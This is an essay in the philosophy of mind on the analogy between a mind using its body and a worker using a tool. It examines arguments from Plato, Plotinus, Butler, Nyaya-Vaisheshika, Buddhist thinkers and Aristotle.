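# Tool use as an analogy for the relation between mind and body

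## What the comparison between bodies and tools claims

The tool-user analogy is the claim that a mind stands to its body, or to parts of its body, as a worker stands to his tools. An early and famous statement of it appears in Plato's *Alcibiades 1* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), where Socrates moves from a shoemaker and his cutting tools to a man and his whole body. Philosophers and theologians have used the comparison ever since, but they have not all meant the same thing by it.

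The general question behind the comparison is what a mind is and how it relates to a body. Dualists hold that mind and body are two different things. Materialists hold that a person is only a body, so a mind is either the body at work or doesn't exist. Hylomorphism is Aristotle's view that the soul is the form of a living body, roughly as a shape is the form of a piece of wax, rather than a second thing inside the body. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and pull away, whatever the creature is made of.

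The analogy suits dualists best because it starts with two things, a user and a tool. But it does not imply that the user is immaterial. Menn (2002), in *Aristotle's Definition of Soul and the Programme of the De Anima*, points out that some of the theories Aristotle argued against took the soul to be a body, made of fire, air or small round atoms, that sat inside the animal and moved it. A materialist can also say that a person uses a hand, provided that the user is the whole organism or its brain.

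A tool, in the ordinary sense, is a detachable object such as a knife. An organ is a part of a living body that has a function in that body, such as an eye or a hand. An instrument is anything that serves to do something, so the term covers both. The user is whatever directs an instrument's use and has the aims that the use serves. The Greek word *organon*, the source of the English "organ", meant a tool, so a Greek writer could use one word for the knife and the eye. This made the comparison easy to state, perhaps too easy, since calling a hand an instrument does not show that anything apart from the body uses it.

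### A shoemaker and his knife

A shoemaker picks up a knife, cuts a sole from a piece of leather and puts the knife down. Four features of this scene could carry over to minds and bodies.

- Distinctness: the shoemaker is one thing and the knife is another.
- Detachability: he can lay the knife aside, and when it is past sharpening he can buy a new one.
- Direction: he decides where the blade goes and when it stops.
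- Purpose: the knife is for cutting leather because people want shoes. Nothing goes well or badly for the knife itself.

Tools in a workshop usually have all of these features, but a thing can have some without the others. A heart patient is distinct from his pacemaker, and it serves his purposes, but he does not direct it and only a surgeon can remove it. A passenger uses a ferry that someone else steers.

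*Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey 2025) reviews biologists' decades of attempts to define tool use in animals. The classical definitions of the 1960s and 1970s all involve a subject that uses a tool to affect a target. Hall's 1963 definition also requires the tool to be "extraneous to the bodily equipment of the animal". Shumaker, Walkup and Beck's definition, which most researchers now take as their reference point, adds that the user must hold and directly manipulate the object and must be responsible for orienting it properly. Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition. Crain and colleagues compared the best-regarded ones in 2013 and found no criterion common to all of them.

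If a tool has to be external to the body, then a body is not literally a tool, and the analogy has to claim that the relation between mind and body resembles the relation between worker and tool. A tool also has a target, the thing it acts on. A knife acts on leather, and it is easy enough to say that a hand acts on a knife, but it is much harder to say what the target is when someone merely sees or thinks.

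### Which features carry over

People who compare a body to a tool think the two are alike in only some ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains terms that John Maynard Keynes introduced for sorting such similarities and differences. The positive analogy consists of the accepted similarities between two things, and the negative analogy of the accepted differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the familiar thing for which nobody yet knows whether the other has a counterpart. Two writers can use the same example of a shoemaker and sort its features differently, so it helps to ask which features each use of the analogy depends on.

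In the *Enneads*, written in the third century, Plotinus compared the soul's presence in the body to a steersman's presence in a ship, but accepted only part of the comparison. A steersman can leave his ship, so the comparison shows how a soul could leave its body. But a steersman is not everywhere in the ship, as Plotinus thought the soul was everywhere in the body. He then compared the soul to the skill of seamanship acting through a living helm, but gave this up because the skill is something outside the helm. Finally, he considered the steersman with his hand on the helm. He granted that the soul moves the body in much that way, but said this still does not explain how the soul is present in the body, its instrument.

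In another passage, Plotinus argued that a soul that uses a body need not share the body's experiences, because a man does not feel everything that happens to his tools. He raised the objection that the eyes are instruments of seeing, and seeing can distress the soul. He replied that one body can pass its condition on to another, but that it is unclear how a body could pass anything on to a soul. This argument depends heavily on the user being distinct from the tool, and pain is a difficult case for it. A shoemaker has to look at his knife to find out that it is chipped, but he can feel damage to his tooth without looking.

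Detachability is also ambiguous, because an agent that "needs" an instrument may depend on it for its existence, its activity or its aims. Campbell (2022), in *The Soul's Tool*, notes a distinction between tools that a task requires and tools that the user could replace with something else. A shoemaker can make shoes without this particular knife, but probably not without any knife. He would still exist without one, though in a world without knives he might never have wanted to make shoes.

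### Six cases

The table applies the four features to six things, with two rows for a computer program because it has two candidates for its user.

| Instrument | Is the user a different thing? | Can the user lay it aside and replace it? | Does the user direct it? | Does its purpose come from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spectacles | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |
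| Artificial leg | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Partly | Mostly |
| Hand | Disputed | No, short of surgery | Mostly | Partly |
| Brain | Disputed | No | Not in any ordinary way | Disputed |
| Program, with the person at the keyboard as user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program, with the agent whose thinking it carries out as user | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed |

Dani and Ramsey describe a theory by Fragaszy and Mangalam in which an animal that grasps an object turns its body into a "body-plus-object system". A person who grips a screwdriver gains a movement that the bare hand lacks, and seems to feel the screw at the far end of the tool. If that is right, then even with a hammer, the easiest case, it is less clear where the user stops during use. The hammer is still detachable, since the carpenter can always put it down.

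Spectacles don't fit easily with the idea that a user directs a tool, because their wearer puts them on, forgets about them and directs his gaze. They also don't alter any object, which the definition by Shumaker and colleagues seems to require of a tool. Dani and Ramsey include tools that only change the flow of information, such as the stick a gorilla uses to check the depth of a stream. If eyes are tools, they would have to be tools of this kind.

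An artificial leg is a tool that does what the old leg did, but it doesn't follow that the old leg was a tool too. A hired nurse can do much of what a mother does without standing in a mother's relation to the child. The artificial leg is also a less typical tool than it looks. Its wearer does not take it up for one job and then put it away, and he did not really choose its purpose, since it had to do what the lost leg did.

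The hand also raises a problem for the idea that the user is distinct from the tool. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, called the hand "a tool of tools" because it takes up the others. The shoemaker moves the knife by moving his hand, but he doesn't pick up anything else to move the hand. Dani and Ramsey leave out hands, claws and beaks for a similar reason. They argue that a subject manipulates tools with these body parts, and that if the parts counted as tools themselves, only two items would remain where tool use requires three. They are deciding how to use a word in biology, and Plato would not have accepted their decision. He would have answered that there are still three items, because the man who uses the hand is not his body.

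The brain fits the comparison with tools worst. People do not hold or aim their brains, and they cannot put them down and pick them up again. Most people also think well without knowing anything about how brains work. Dualists and materialists disagree about whether the mind is distinct from the brain, as a user is distinct from a tool, so neither side can start by assuming that similarity.

An accountant's spreadsheet is fully a tool, and so is a chess program for the person who runs it. But if there is an agent playing the chess at all, the program is its implementation, the structure that carries out its thinking, and it is hard to point to any separate thing that uses the program. The program also chooses its own moves, while someone else has decided that it should play, so its direction and its purpose have different sources. The idea of a tool that directs itself is old. Menn cites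 a remark in Aristotle's *Politics* that owners would not need slaves if tools could work like the statues of Daedalus or the tripods of Hephaestus, which moved by themselves. Menn adds that such a tool would be more like a slave, or one's own hand, than an ordinary tool.

### Argument and model

Some writers use the analogy to prove something, and others use it to picture something. An argument from analogy, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, has two premises and a conclusion. Applied to tools and bodies it runs:

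1. Bodies are similar to tools in certain known respects.
2. Tools have some further feature.
3. Therefore bodies have that feature too, or one like it.

The conclusion of an argument from analogy is not certain, and how much support it gets varies a great deal from one argument to another. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes, because similar equations govern both. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, but these similarities give his conclusion very little support.

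The English theologian Joseph Butler used the analogy as an argument in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). When a man decides to look at something through a microscope or walk somewhere with a staff, his eyes and feet no more make the decision than the microscope and staff do. Butler inferred that we have the same kind of relation to our eyes and limbs as to those objects, though perhaps not in the same degree, and that there is therefore no probability that losing them destroys us. The similarity is real, but the argument depends mainly on the step from "eyes do not make decisions" to "eyes are related to us only as a microscope is", which somebody who thinks that a person is a living body will reject. The examples also leave open whether the brain makes the decisions, because they concern only eyes and limbs.

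The comparison claims less when it is used as a model. Menn reads Aristotle as taking crafts as a model of how something that does not itself change can move and order something else. Aristotle applied this model even to the souls of plants, which do not possess crafts. The Stanford entry reports Daniela Bailer-Jones's distinction that an analogy's success depends on how similar the two things are, while a model is good if it gives access to the phenomenon. So the fact that brains, unlike hammers, cannot be laid aside may defeat an argument based on the comparison without undermining a model meant only to show how one thing directs another.

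In practice, people slide from using the comparison as a picture to drawing conclusions from it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, observes that analogies invite us to project inferences from one case to the other. Someone who pictures the mind as a craftsman and the body as its tool may soon find it natural to think that the mind can leave the body behind, as a craftsman leaves his tools at the end of the day. An analogy can also guide research for years and turn out to be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms resonated like tuning forks, and searched the spectra of light for the patterns this would produce. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in a different way.

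### What the comparison has served to do

The tool-user analogy has had five main jobs, and they do not all need the same features.

The comparison has been used to say what a person is. Plato has Socrates conclude that a man is the user of his body. For this to be true, the user must be distinct from the body and direct it, but he need not be able to leave it.

Writers have used the comparison to explain why bodies are structured as they are. In Plato's *Timaeus*, as Campbell describes it, people have coiled intestines so that they can go longer without food and have some chance of doing philosophy. This use of the comparison requires the instrument to have a purpose and to be well suited to its work, but it doesn't require soul and body to be separable.

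The comparison has been used to rank what we should care for. Socrates tells Alcibiades that shoemaking improves shoes and gymnastics improves feet, and that a man who looks after his belongings is not yet looking after himself. The ranking depends on the user being distinct from the thing he uses, and on the user giving that thing its purpose rather than the reverse.

People have used the analogy to explain mental decline, saying that a failing brain hampers the mind as a blunt knife hampers a good shoemaker. This explanation requires that the mind keep its abilities while the brain gets worse, as the shoemaker keeps his skill when his knife goes blunt.

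The comparison has also been used to argue that a person could survive death. This is its most demanding use, because the person would have to be separable from the whole body at once, and ordinary tool use offers no example of that. A shoemaker who loses his knife, or even his hands, still has a body.

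## Plato's argument that the user is different from the thing used

In Plato's *Alcibiades 1*, Socrates talks to an ambitious young Athenian who is about to enter politics. Socrates thinks he should improve himself first. Just as nobody could learn how to improve shoes without knowing what a shoe is, the two men cannot work out how to improve themselves until they know what they are. Socrates approaches this question by asking who uses what.

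Scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote the *Alcibiades I*. Werner (2013), in *The Self-Seeing Soul in the Alcibiades I*, is convinced by the arguments that he did, but does not try to settle the matter. Who wrote the dialogue doesn't affect the quality of its reasoning, but the doubt is a reason to be cautious about treating that reasoning as Plato's own considered view.

### The two steps

Socrates first argues that a man is not his body.

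1. A shoemaker is different from the knife he cuts with.
2. In general, a user is different from whatever he uses.
3. A shoemaker uses his hands and eyes as well as his knife.
4. So he is different from his hands and eyes.
5. A man uses his whole body.
6. So a man is different from his body.

Socrates bases the general claim in line 2 on three examples. The first is Socrates himself, who uses speech to talk to Alcibiades. When Alcibiades doesn't follow, Socrates adds a shoemaker, who uses round and square tools, and a harper. Alcibiades then agrees that the user and the thing used are always different.

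A whole is also different from each of its parts, so a man who consisted of a soul and a body together would be different from his body too. Socrates therefore needs a further argument to show that a man is a soul and nothing else. Plato gives it to him immediately afterwards:

1. A man is a soul, a body, or both together.
2. A man rules his body.
3. Since the man rules the body, the body does not rule itself.
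4. Soul and body together do not rule the body, because one of the two has no share in the ruling.
5. So a man is either nothing at all or a soul.

Socrates has switched here from "using" to "ruling", and Alcibiades lets this pass without comment. Line 3 also assumes that nothing can rule itself, much like the earlier assumption that nothing can use itself.

Line 4 is also weak, because a whole can do something that one of its parts does not help to do. A football team, for example, can score a goal even if its goalkeeper has no share in the scoring. A Platonist might answer that, strictly speaking, the striker scored. But then Socrates has shown at most that the soul rules. He has not shown that a man is whichever part of him rules, just as the fact that the striker scored would not show that the team is the striker.

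Socrates says it will do if he and Alcibiades have proved the conclusion "tolerably, though not exactly". The proof is inexact because they have skipped a longer inquiry into what he calls the same-in-itself. Werner thinks this phrase could refer to the soul in general, or to a Platonic Form that makes each self the self it is. He says the argument stands on "rather shaky" ground, and points out that readers can raise the objections that Alcibiades is too inept to raise.

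### Looking after oneself and one's belongings

Socrates uses the argument to reach a practical conclusion. If a man is his soul, then his body is one of his belongings, so tending it is not tending himself, and his money is even further removed from him. A physician's skill does not give him knowledge of himself, and farmers and craftsmen are even further from self-knowledge, because their skills concern only the things that serve the body. Plato applies the same reasoning to love. A man who loves Alcibiades' body loves something that belongs to Alcibiades and will leave when its beauty fades, but Socrates will stay because he loves Alcibiades' soul.

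Much of this advice can still be right if the argument fails. Someone who believes that he is a living body can still think that his judgment deserves more care than his looks. But he will not accept that a doctor who sets his broken leg has only repaired his property. A doctor who cures a delirium is a harder case for Socrates, because the cure improves the patient's thinking.

The fact that the body is only a belonging doesn't justify neglecting it. Campbell argues that for Plato the soul needs the body as a tool, particularly for perception. In the *Timaeus* a god gives us sight so that we can watch the regular motions of the heavens and use them to correct the motions of our own thought. On Campbell's reading, leaving the body behind is still desirable, but only someone who has first used it properly can do so.

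Later in the conversation, Socrates says he was not quite correct to allow that some people know their belongings without knowing themselves. His reason is that a single art has to discern a man, his belongings, and the belongings of his belongings. If so, a physician who does not know himself does not properly know what belongs to him either.

### Can a thing use itself?

If anything can use itself, users are not always different from what they use. The most promising examples come from thinking. Epictetus observes in his *Discourses*, a collection of Stoic teaching from around the start of the second century, that most skills cannot examine themselves. A man can use grammar to decide which words to write to his friend, but not whether he should write. Reason is the exception, since it examines itself as well as everything else.

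Epictetus explains why reason can examine itself in a chapter titled *How the reasoning faculty contemplates itself*. A skill can examine itself only if it is the same kind of thing as its subject matter. Leatherworking deals with hides but is not itself a hide, so it cannot examine itself. Reason exists so that we can make proper use of impressions, the Stoic term for the ways things appear to us. It is itself made up of impressions of a certain kind, so it is part of its own subject matter. Epictetus's translator quotes the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who goes further and says that the rational soul makes itself what it chooses to be.

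A Platonist could reply that examining something is not the same as using it. A man who looks at his face in a mirror is not using his face. But people who reason about their own reasoning often use it as well as examine it. For example, a bookkeeper who knows that she makes mistakes under pressure uses her reason to correct her reason when she adds up a column twice.

When someone checks a sum by adding it again, the Platonist can say that one thing still works on another, because the second addition checks the first. A surgeon who operates on his own leg uses his hands on his leg, and perhaps a computer program that alters itself has one part that rewrites another. This reply keeps the user distinct from the thing used, but it also supports the materialist. If self-use means that one part uses another, then a body can also rule itself, with the brain directing the hands, and Socrates was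 wrong to say that it cannot.

Socrates tells Alcibiades that an eye can see itself by looking into the pupil of another eye, where it finds a small reflection, and that a soul that wants to know itself must likewise look at a soul. Werner takes this to mean that people come to know themselves in philosophical conversation, where Socrates can show Alcibiades an ignorance that he would not notice alone. The eye still sees itself, even though it needs another eye to do so, and a thing might need some similar means to use itself.

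A more damaging example comes from Plato's *Cleitophon* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1929), whose main speaker praises Socrates for several arguments about use. A man who does not know how to use his eyes, ears, whole body or lyre had better not use them. Likewise, a man who does not know how to use his soul had better keep it at rest and not live, or, if he must live, hand over the rudder of his will to somebody who has learned to steer men. If a man uses his soul, and users always differ from what they use, then a man is not his soul, and Socrates' argument proves too much. Werner credits David Johnson with the related criticism that Socrates neglects the possibility that a soul is itself used or rules itself.

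The Platonist's best course is probably to admit that souls can use and rule themselves but deny that anything else can. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato has Socrates argue that a soul moves itself, whereas a body without a soul gets its motion from outside. On that view, the soul can rule itself and the body cannot, as Socrates wanted. But the conclusion then depends on a theory of the soul that a materialist has no reason to accept, rather than on the example of the shoemaker and his knife.

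### From hands and eyes to the whole body

Socrates suggests that a man uses his whole body, and Alcibiades agrees at once, though Socrates gives no reason beyond the examples of the hands and eyes. Even if a man uses every part of his body at one time or another, it doesn't follow that he ever uses all of it at once. Five friends can carry a sixth, and they can take turns until all six have been carried, but no one is left to carry all six together.

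The user of a body part might be the rest of the body. When a shoemaker uses his hand, the user could be the rest of his body, including the eyes that guide the hand. When he uses his eyes to look for a dropped awl, the user could be the rest of his body, including the neck and legs that move his eyes to the right place. The user would then differ from the thing used each time, as Socrates says it must, but nothing apart from the body would be using anything.

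Some actions seem to use the whole body at once. A protester who lies down across a gateway is using all of it as a barrier, including the weight of his brain. But people also say that he is using himself as a barrier, and that a policeman who walks down a dangerous street to draw out a robber is using himself as bait. A Platonist will insist that the protester and the policeman are really using their bodies, but he can't take this for granted, because whether they *are* their bodies is the question at issue.

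A better argument starts from the fact that the shoemaker who sees the leather is also the one who cuts it. If the body minus the hand used the hand, and the body minus the eyes used the eyes, the shoemaker would contain two overlapping but different users. It is natural to conclude instead that a single user uses every part, and is therefore different from every part.

This is a good reply to the idea that the parts take turns as the user, but it doesn't show that the user is a soul. A materialist can say that the single user is the brain, or that it is the whole organism, which differs from each of its parts as a country differs from its army. To rule out the brain, the Platonist would have to show that a person uses his brain too, and the shoemaker example doesn't show that.

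### Using a knife and using a hand

Socrates also assumes that "use" means the same thing throughout the argument. But a shoemaker does not pick up his hand the way he picks up his knife. If he had to use something else before he could use any limb, he could never begin to move.

The word "use" covers more than tools. People also use tact and influence. A woman is different from the tact she uses, but not in the way a shoemaker is different from his knife, because tact is a way of behaving and not a second object. Speech, Socrates' first example, looks more like tact than like a knife. He says himself that talking and using speech are the same thing, so speech seems to be something he does. Werner calls this example "questionable and undefended" and asks whether a soul might in some sense be its *logos*, the Greek word here for speech.

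A Platonist could define "using" a thing broadly, as directing it towards an end of one's own, so that the word covers both knives and hands. In this sense a man certainly uses his hands, and he may use his whole body. But the examples Socrates used to persuade Alcibiades that user and used always differ were tools, which people pick up and handle. They do not show that people differ from everything they direct towards their ends. A student who sets her mind to a problem directs her mind towards an end of her own, and if she is her mind, she is using herself.

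The most serious objection seems to be that "use" is ambiguous. If it means handling a separate object, then users do differ from what they use, but nobody uses his whole body in this sense. If it means directing something towards an end, then people do use their bodies, but they may also use themselves. The Platonist needs a meaning on which we use our bodies but never ourselves, and he has to explain it without assuming that we are different from our bodies.

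### The soul behind the senses

Socrates gives a more careful account of bodily instruments in Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921). After Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is perception, Socrates asks him whether the eyes are what we see *by* or what we see *through*. Burnyeat (1976), in *Plato on the Grammar of Perceiving*, explains that the question contrasts two Greek constructions, one with the word for the sense organ in the dative case (roughly "with the eyes") and one with the preposition *dia* ("through").

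Theaetetus says that we perceive "through" the senses, and Socrates approves. Socrates says it would be strange if many senses sat inside us as if we were wooden horses of Troy. The soldiers inside the Trojan horse could each have noticed different things without anyone noticing all of them. Socrates holds that the senses must unite in one power, "whether we should call it soul or something else", which perceives through them as instruments.

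He then argues for this single power. We cannot hear colours or see sounds, so a thought about both a sound and a colour cannot reach us through sight alone or hearing alone. Yet we do have such thoughts, for instance that both exist, that they differ and that together they are two. We would use the tongue to find out whether they were bitter, so Socrates asks which organ we use to find out whether they exist or are alike. Theaetetus answers that there does not seem to be one, and that the soul views such things by itself. Socrates infers that knowledge lies in reasoning about our sensations and not in having them, so perception cannot be knowledge.

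This is a better argument for a single user than anything in *Alcibiades 1*, because it gives a reason why the same thing must receive what comes through the eyes and what comes through the ears. It does not show that this thing is separate from the body. A brain connected to both eyes and ears could compare a colour with a sound, and Socrates deliberately leaves the name of the power open. To rule out the brain, he would need to establish that we think about existence, likeness and number without using a bodily organ. Theaetetus says only that it appears so to him.

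The claim that the soul does some things without an organ also matters because of what philosophers call the homunculus objection, from the Latin for "little man". Suppose that a man sees because something inside him looks out through his eyes. If that thing has eyes of its own, then something else must look out through those, and so on for ever. If it can see without eyes, it is not obvious why the man needs his.

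A Platonist can fairly reply that the endless series stops at the soul, because only instruments need users and the soul is not an instrument. Theaetetus's soul, for example, compares things without any organ and needs nothing further inside it to do so. Campbell describes a complication in the *Phaedo*, where Plato says both that philosophers must keep perception out of their reasoning and that people recover forgotten knowledge by using their senses. Even so, a soul might need the senses to prompt its thinking without needing an organ to think with.

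But stopping the series does not explain seeing, because saying that the soul sees through the eyes identifies what sees without explaining how. Plato did suggest a mechanism in the *Timaeus*. As Campbell describes it, an object outside us sets off a motion that travels through the body, apparently in the blood, until it strikes the circular motions of reason in the head and throws them off course. This leaves open why disturbing those motions should result in seeing, and materialists face much the same question about the brain. The homunculus objection therefore shows that adding a soul does not help explain seeing, but it does not show that the soul is unnecessary.

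### Axes and ears in Indian philosophy

Philosophers in India also argued from tools to a user. The allied schools of Nyaya and Vaisheshika believed in an enduring self, which they called *atman*. *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy*, an encyclopedia article, describes Nyaya as aiming at liberation through knowledge. The third book of the school's founding text, the *Nyaya Sutras* (translated by Vidyabhusana, 1913), contains successive arguments that the soul is not the senses, the body or the mind.

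The Vaisheshika philosopher Prashastapada put the argument in terms of tools, and Shridhara expanded it in a commentary in the tenth century. Jha (1915), in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*, translates them both. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Perceiving a sound is an action, and actions require an instrument, as cutting requires an axe.
2. The instrument of hearing is the organ of hearing.
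3. An intelligent agent works every instrument, as a carpenter works his axe.
4. So an intelligent agent works the organ of hearing.
5. This agent is not the body, the senses or the mind.
6. So it is something else, the self.

Shridhara argues more fully than Socrates against the alternatives to a self. He says the body is not conscious, because it is a material product, like a jar, and because dead bodies have no consciousness. If the body's constituents were conscious, it would contain many conscious beings, with nothing to make them act for one purpose. The senses are not conscious either, since a man who has lost an eye still remembers what he saw with it. For Shridhara, the mind is another instrument, a minute inner organ. Because it is so small, it can touch only one sense at a time, which explains why we don't see, taste and smell everything at once.

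The argument from memory is stronger because it does not depend on the comparison with axes. If the eye did the seeing, the memory should have been lost with the eye. Prashastapada adds that when we see a thing and recall its taste, something changes in the mouth, so one agent must be aware of both the sight and the taste, like a person looking through two windows. This is close to Socrates' point about sounds and colours and has the same limit, since that agent could be the brain. Shridhara partly concedes this about the mind. He says that if an opponent holds that the mind perceives, and gives it a further inner organ to perceive with, he and the opponent disagree only about a name.

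Line 3, which says that an intelligent agent uses every instrument, is the most open to doubt. To show that the sense organs are instruments, Shridhara says that they make things perceptible, as a lamp does. But a lamp doesn't need anyone to wield it, and it keeps lighting a room after everyone has left. He could reasonably answer that a lamp reveals nothing unless someone is there to see, but this only shows that it needs an observer, not that it needs a user. Classical Samkhya and Advaita Vedanta, two other Indian schools, thought of the self as pure awareness and denied that agency really belongs to it.

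Shridhara also holds that no action occurs without an instrument. This leads to a difficulty like the homunculus objection, but with tools in place of users. When the self applies the mind to the ear, that seems to be an action too, so it would require another instrument, and applying that instrument would require yet another.

### The Buddhist reply

Buddhists rejected the division of an event into an agent and his instrument. *Indian Logic Part 01* explains that where a Nyaya author would speak of an agent applying an instrument, a Buddhist would speak of an aggregate of causes producing an effect, with no fundamental distinction among the causes. In the Nyaya example, a soul sees a jar with an eye just as a reaper cuts a paddy plant with a sickle. For a Buddhist, the eye, the jar and whatever else contributes are conditions on which the seeing depends, and none of them owns the seeing.

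The best-known Buddhist illustration is in the *Questions of Milinda*, a dialogue between the monk Nagasena and Milinda, a Greek king who ruled in north-west India. Nagasena says that his name is only a name and that no person is to be found behind it. The king objects that in that case nobody wears the monk's robes or keeps his vows. Nagasena asks how the king travelled, and the king says by chariot. Nagasena then asks whether the chariot is its pole, its axle, its wheels, all of these together, or something apart from them. The king says no each time, and then admits that "chariot" is a term we use because the parts are there. Nagasena says that the same is true of his own name.

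Socrates raised a similar possibility when he said that a man is either nothing at all or a soul, but he didn't examine it. Nagasena's view is more moderate than "nothing at all" suggests. He thinks that names for people are useful and correct in ordinary life, but denies that a name picks out one further thing beyond the parts. Prashastapada also compared a person to a chariot, and inferred a self from the body's purposeful movements as we infer a charioteer from the movement of a chariot. A defender of his view could reply that a chariot doesn't steer itself, even if "chariot" is only a name for the parts, but a Buddhist would answer that the charioteer is also a collection of parts.

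Shridhara also thought that only a lasting self could explain memory. He considers an opponent who holds, as Buddhists did, that a mind is a series of momentary cognitions. The opponent says that today's cognition can recall what yesterday's perceived because yesterday's caused it, whereas a son doesn't remember what his father saw because their cognitions aren't causally linked. Jha gives Shridhara's answer that without a self, nobody would be aware of both cognitions, so nobody could find out that the first had caused the second. This seems to miss the opponent's point. A woman can remember yesterday's dinner without knowing what caused her memory, so the opponent needs only the causal link, not anyone's knowledge of it.

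The *Questions of Milinda* also directly attacks the idea of a self that looks out through the senses. King Milinda suggests that a living principle inside us sees through the eye and hears through the ear, just as he and Nagasena can look out of whichever palace window they like. Nagasena replies that this principle should then see through the ear too. And since people see better when they put their heads out of an open window, it should see better with the eyes removed. He says that sight arises from the eye and the things in front of it, together with other conditions such as attention.

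This argument works well against the comparison to windows, which are only gaps in a wall, but less well against the comparison to instruments, because a carpenter cannot saw with a hammer and does not cut better without his axe.

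## Aristotle's version: the body as an instrument made for its soul

Aristotle spent twenty years in Plato's school, and in some of his early writing the soul is an unhappy user of its body. Menn quotes a fragment of the *Protrepticus*, a lost work, in which Aristotle compares the soul's attachment to the sense organs to a torture attributed to the Etruscans, in which living captives were tied face to face with corpses. In another fragment he writes that the soul rules the body and uses it as an instrument. Aristotle continued to call the body an instrument, but by the time he wrote *On the Soul* he had changed his view of what uses it.

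### Carpentry and flutes

In the first book of *On the Soul* (407b), Aristotle complains that earlier thinkers tried to say what a soul is without describing the body that receives it. They wrote as if any soul could put on any body, as in the Pythagorean stories of reincarnation. He says this is almost like saying that carpentry could clothe itself in flutes, because a craft has to use its own tools and a soul has to use its own body.

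Menn points out that Aristotle is criticizing his predecessors for leaving out half of the subject, the body, and not for treating soul and body as two things, though the passage may look like an attack on dualism. Saying that a soul is a kind of fire, or a number that moves itself, doesn't explain why human souls are found only in human bodies. Aristotle returns to the complaint in the second book of *De Anima (On the Soul)*, where he says that a soul is "not a body but something relative to a body", and so needs a body of a definite kind.

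Aristotle's point is that a soul in the wrong body could not do its work at all, not just that it would do it badly. A carpenter who had only flutes could knock in a nail with one, but could not saw, plane or join wood, which is what carpentry consists of.

### What "organic" means

Aristotle defines the soul as the first actuality of a natural body that potentially has life. A lump of bronze is potentially a statue, and it becomes an actual one when a sculptor gives it the right shape. Some actualities come in two grades. A woman who has learned geometry knows it even while asleep, and she uses her knowledge when she works on a proof. A first actuality is like the knowledge she has while asleep. Sleeping animals have souls too, so Aristotle thinks of a soul as a standing capacity for the activities of life, such as feeding, perceiving and moving.

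He then gives a second definition of the soul, as the first actuality of a natural "organic" body. W. D. Ross, who edited the Greek text, took "organic" to mean equipped with organs. Menn agrees with Stephen Everson that the Greek word never has this meaning elsewhere in Aristotle and that it means "instrumental", so an organic body is one that serves as an instrument. Everson concluded that Aristotle must be defining the soul of a single organ, such as an eye, and that an animal has as many souls as it has organs. Menn rejects this because Aristotle compares the whole body to an axe before he says anything about its parts.

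Menn also cites a passage from *Parts of Animals* in which Aristotle compares the body to an axe. An axe must be hard in order to cut, so it must be made of bronze or iron. Aristotle says the body and each of its parts are also for something, so the body must have a certain structure and be made of certain materials.

Scholars have resisted this reading because they assume that the organs serve the body, which would leave the whole body with nothing to serve. Aristotle holds that the organs and the whole body all serve the soul. He agrees with the *Alcibiades* that something uses the whole body, but he does not think it follows that this user is the man.

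The body does not have to be the soul's instrument just because the soul is its form. A bronze triangle has a triangular form, but the bronze does nothing for that form's benefit. Aristotle distinguishes two senses of "for the sake of". A surgeon operates for the sake of health, which is her goal, and for the sake of her patient, who benefits. On Menn's reading, the body exists for the soul's sake in the second sense, with the soul as the beneficiary. Menn says that describing soul and body merely as form and matter is like describing Jocasta and Oedipus merely as mother and son. Both descriptions are true, but each leaves out another important relation.

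### The axe and the severed hand

Aristotle asks us to imagine that an axe were a natural body. Its soul would then be what makes it an axe, its power to cut, and without that power it would be an axe only in name. A real axe has no soul, because it cannot start or stop its own movement. Similarly, if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and an eye that cannot see is no more an eye than a painted one. In the *Politics* he says that a hand that no longer belongs to a living body is a hand only in the sense that a stone hand is.

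Aristotle's own comparison brings out a large difference between organs and ordinary tools. An axe is still an axe when nobody is using it, and it can cut wood as soon as somebody picks it up. A severed hand cannot grip and soon rots, so a hand needs the living body to remain a hand.

Part of his claim is about how to use the word "hand", and a pathologist isn't confused when she calls a dead person's hand a hand. But the difference between the hand and the axe remains whatever we call them. Surgeons can sometimes sew a severed hand back on, though, so for some hours it seems more like the axe on the shelf than Aristotle allowed. He says that a body that has lost its soul is not even potentially alive, and presumably he would have said that a severed hand is not potentially a hand.

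Aristotle's view of dead bodies also makes it harder to treat a living body as material that a soul takes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000) notes that bronze can exist as a lump before it becomes a statue, whereas a human body does not exist before it has a soul, because having a soul makes it a human body. If that is right, a human body is unlike a knife, which can be complete before it has a user.

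### The craftsman and the craft

Plato compared the soul to a craftsman. Aristotle sometimes did too, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that the soul is to the body as a craftsman is to his tool and a master is to his slave. Elsewhere it is unclear whether he means the craftsman or the craft, as when he says that calling the soul fire is like calling a saw "the carpenter or the art of carpentry". But Menn argues that in Aristotle's mature view the soul is properly like the craft, with a possible exception for the rational soul.

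A carpenter exists apart from his tools and could sell them and take up another trade. Carpentry cannot be separated from its tools in this way, because it is a capacity for a particular kind of work, and we cannot say what it is without mentioning that work and the tools it requires. Carpentry also directs the saw without being changed, whereas a carpenter can injure himself with his own hammer. In Aristotle's example, the food a doctor prescribes grows warm as it acts on the patient, but the patient has no effect on the art of medicine, even if the doctor catches his fever.

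With this distinction, we can set out the remark about flutes as an argument:

1. A craft can operate only through tools that can do its work.
2. A soul stands to its body as a craft stands to its tools.
3. So a soul can operate only through a body that can do its work.

If we replace "craft" with "craftsman" in line 2, the conclusion no longer follows. Menn says that the art of using a dog's body could not take on a horse's body, but that a craftsman could move from the dog to the horse if he could learn a new skill. Reincarnation across species is therefore impossible only if the soul is like a skill, rather than something that has skills.

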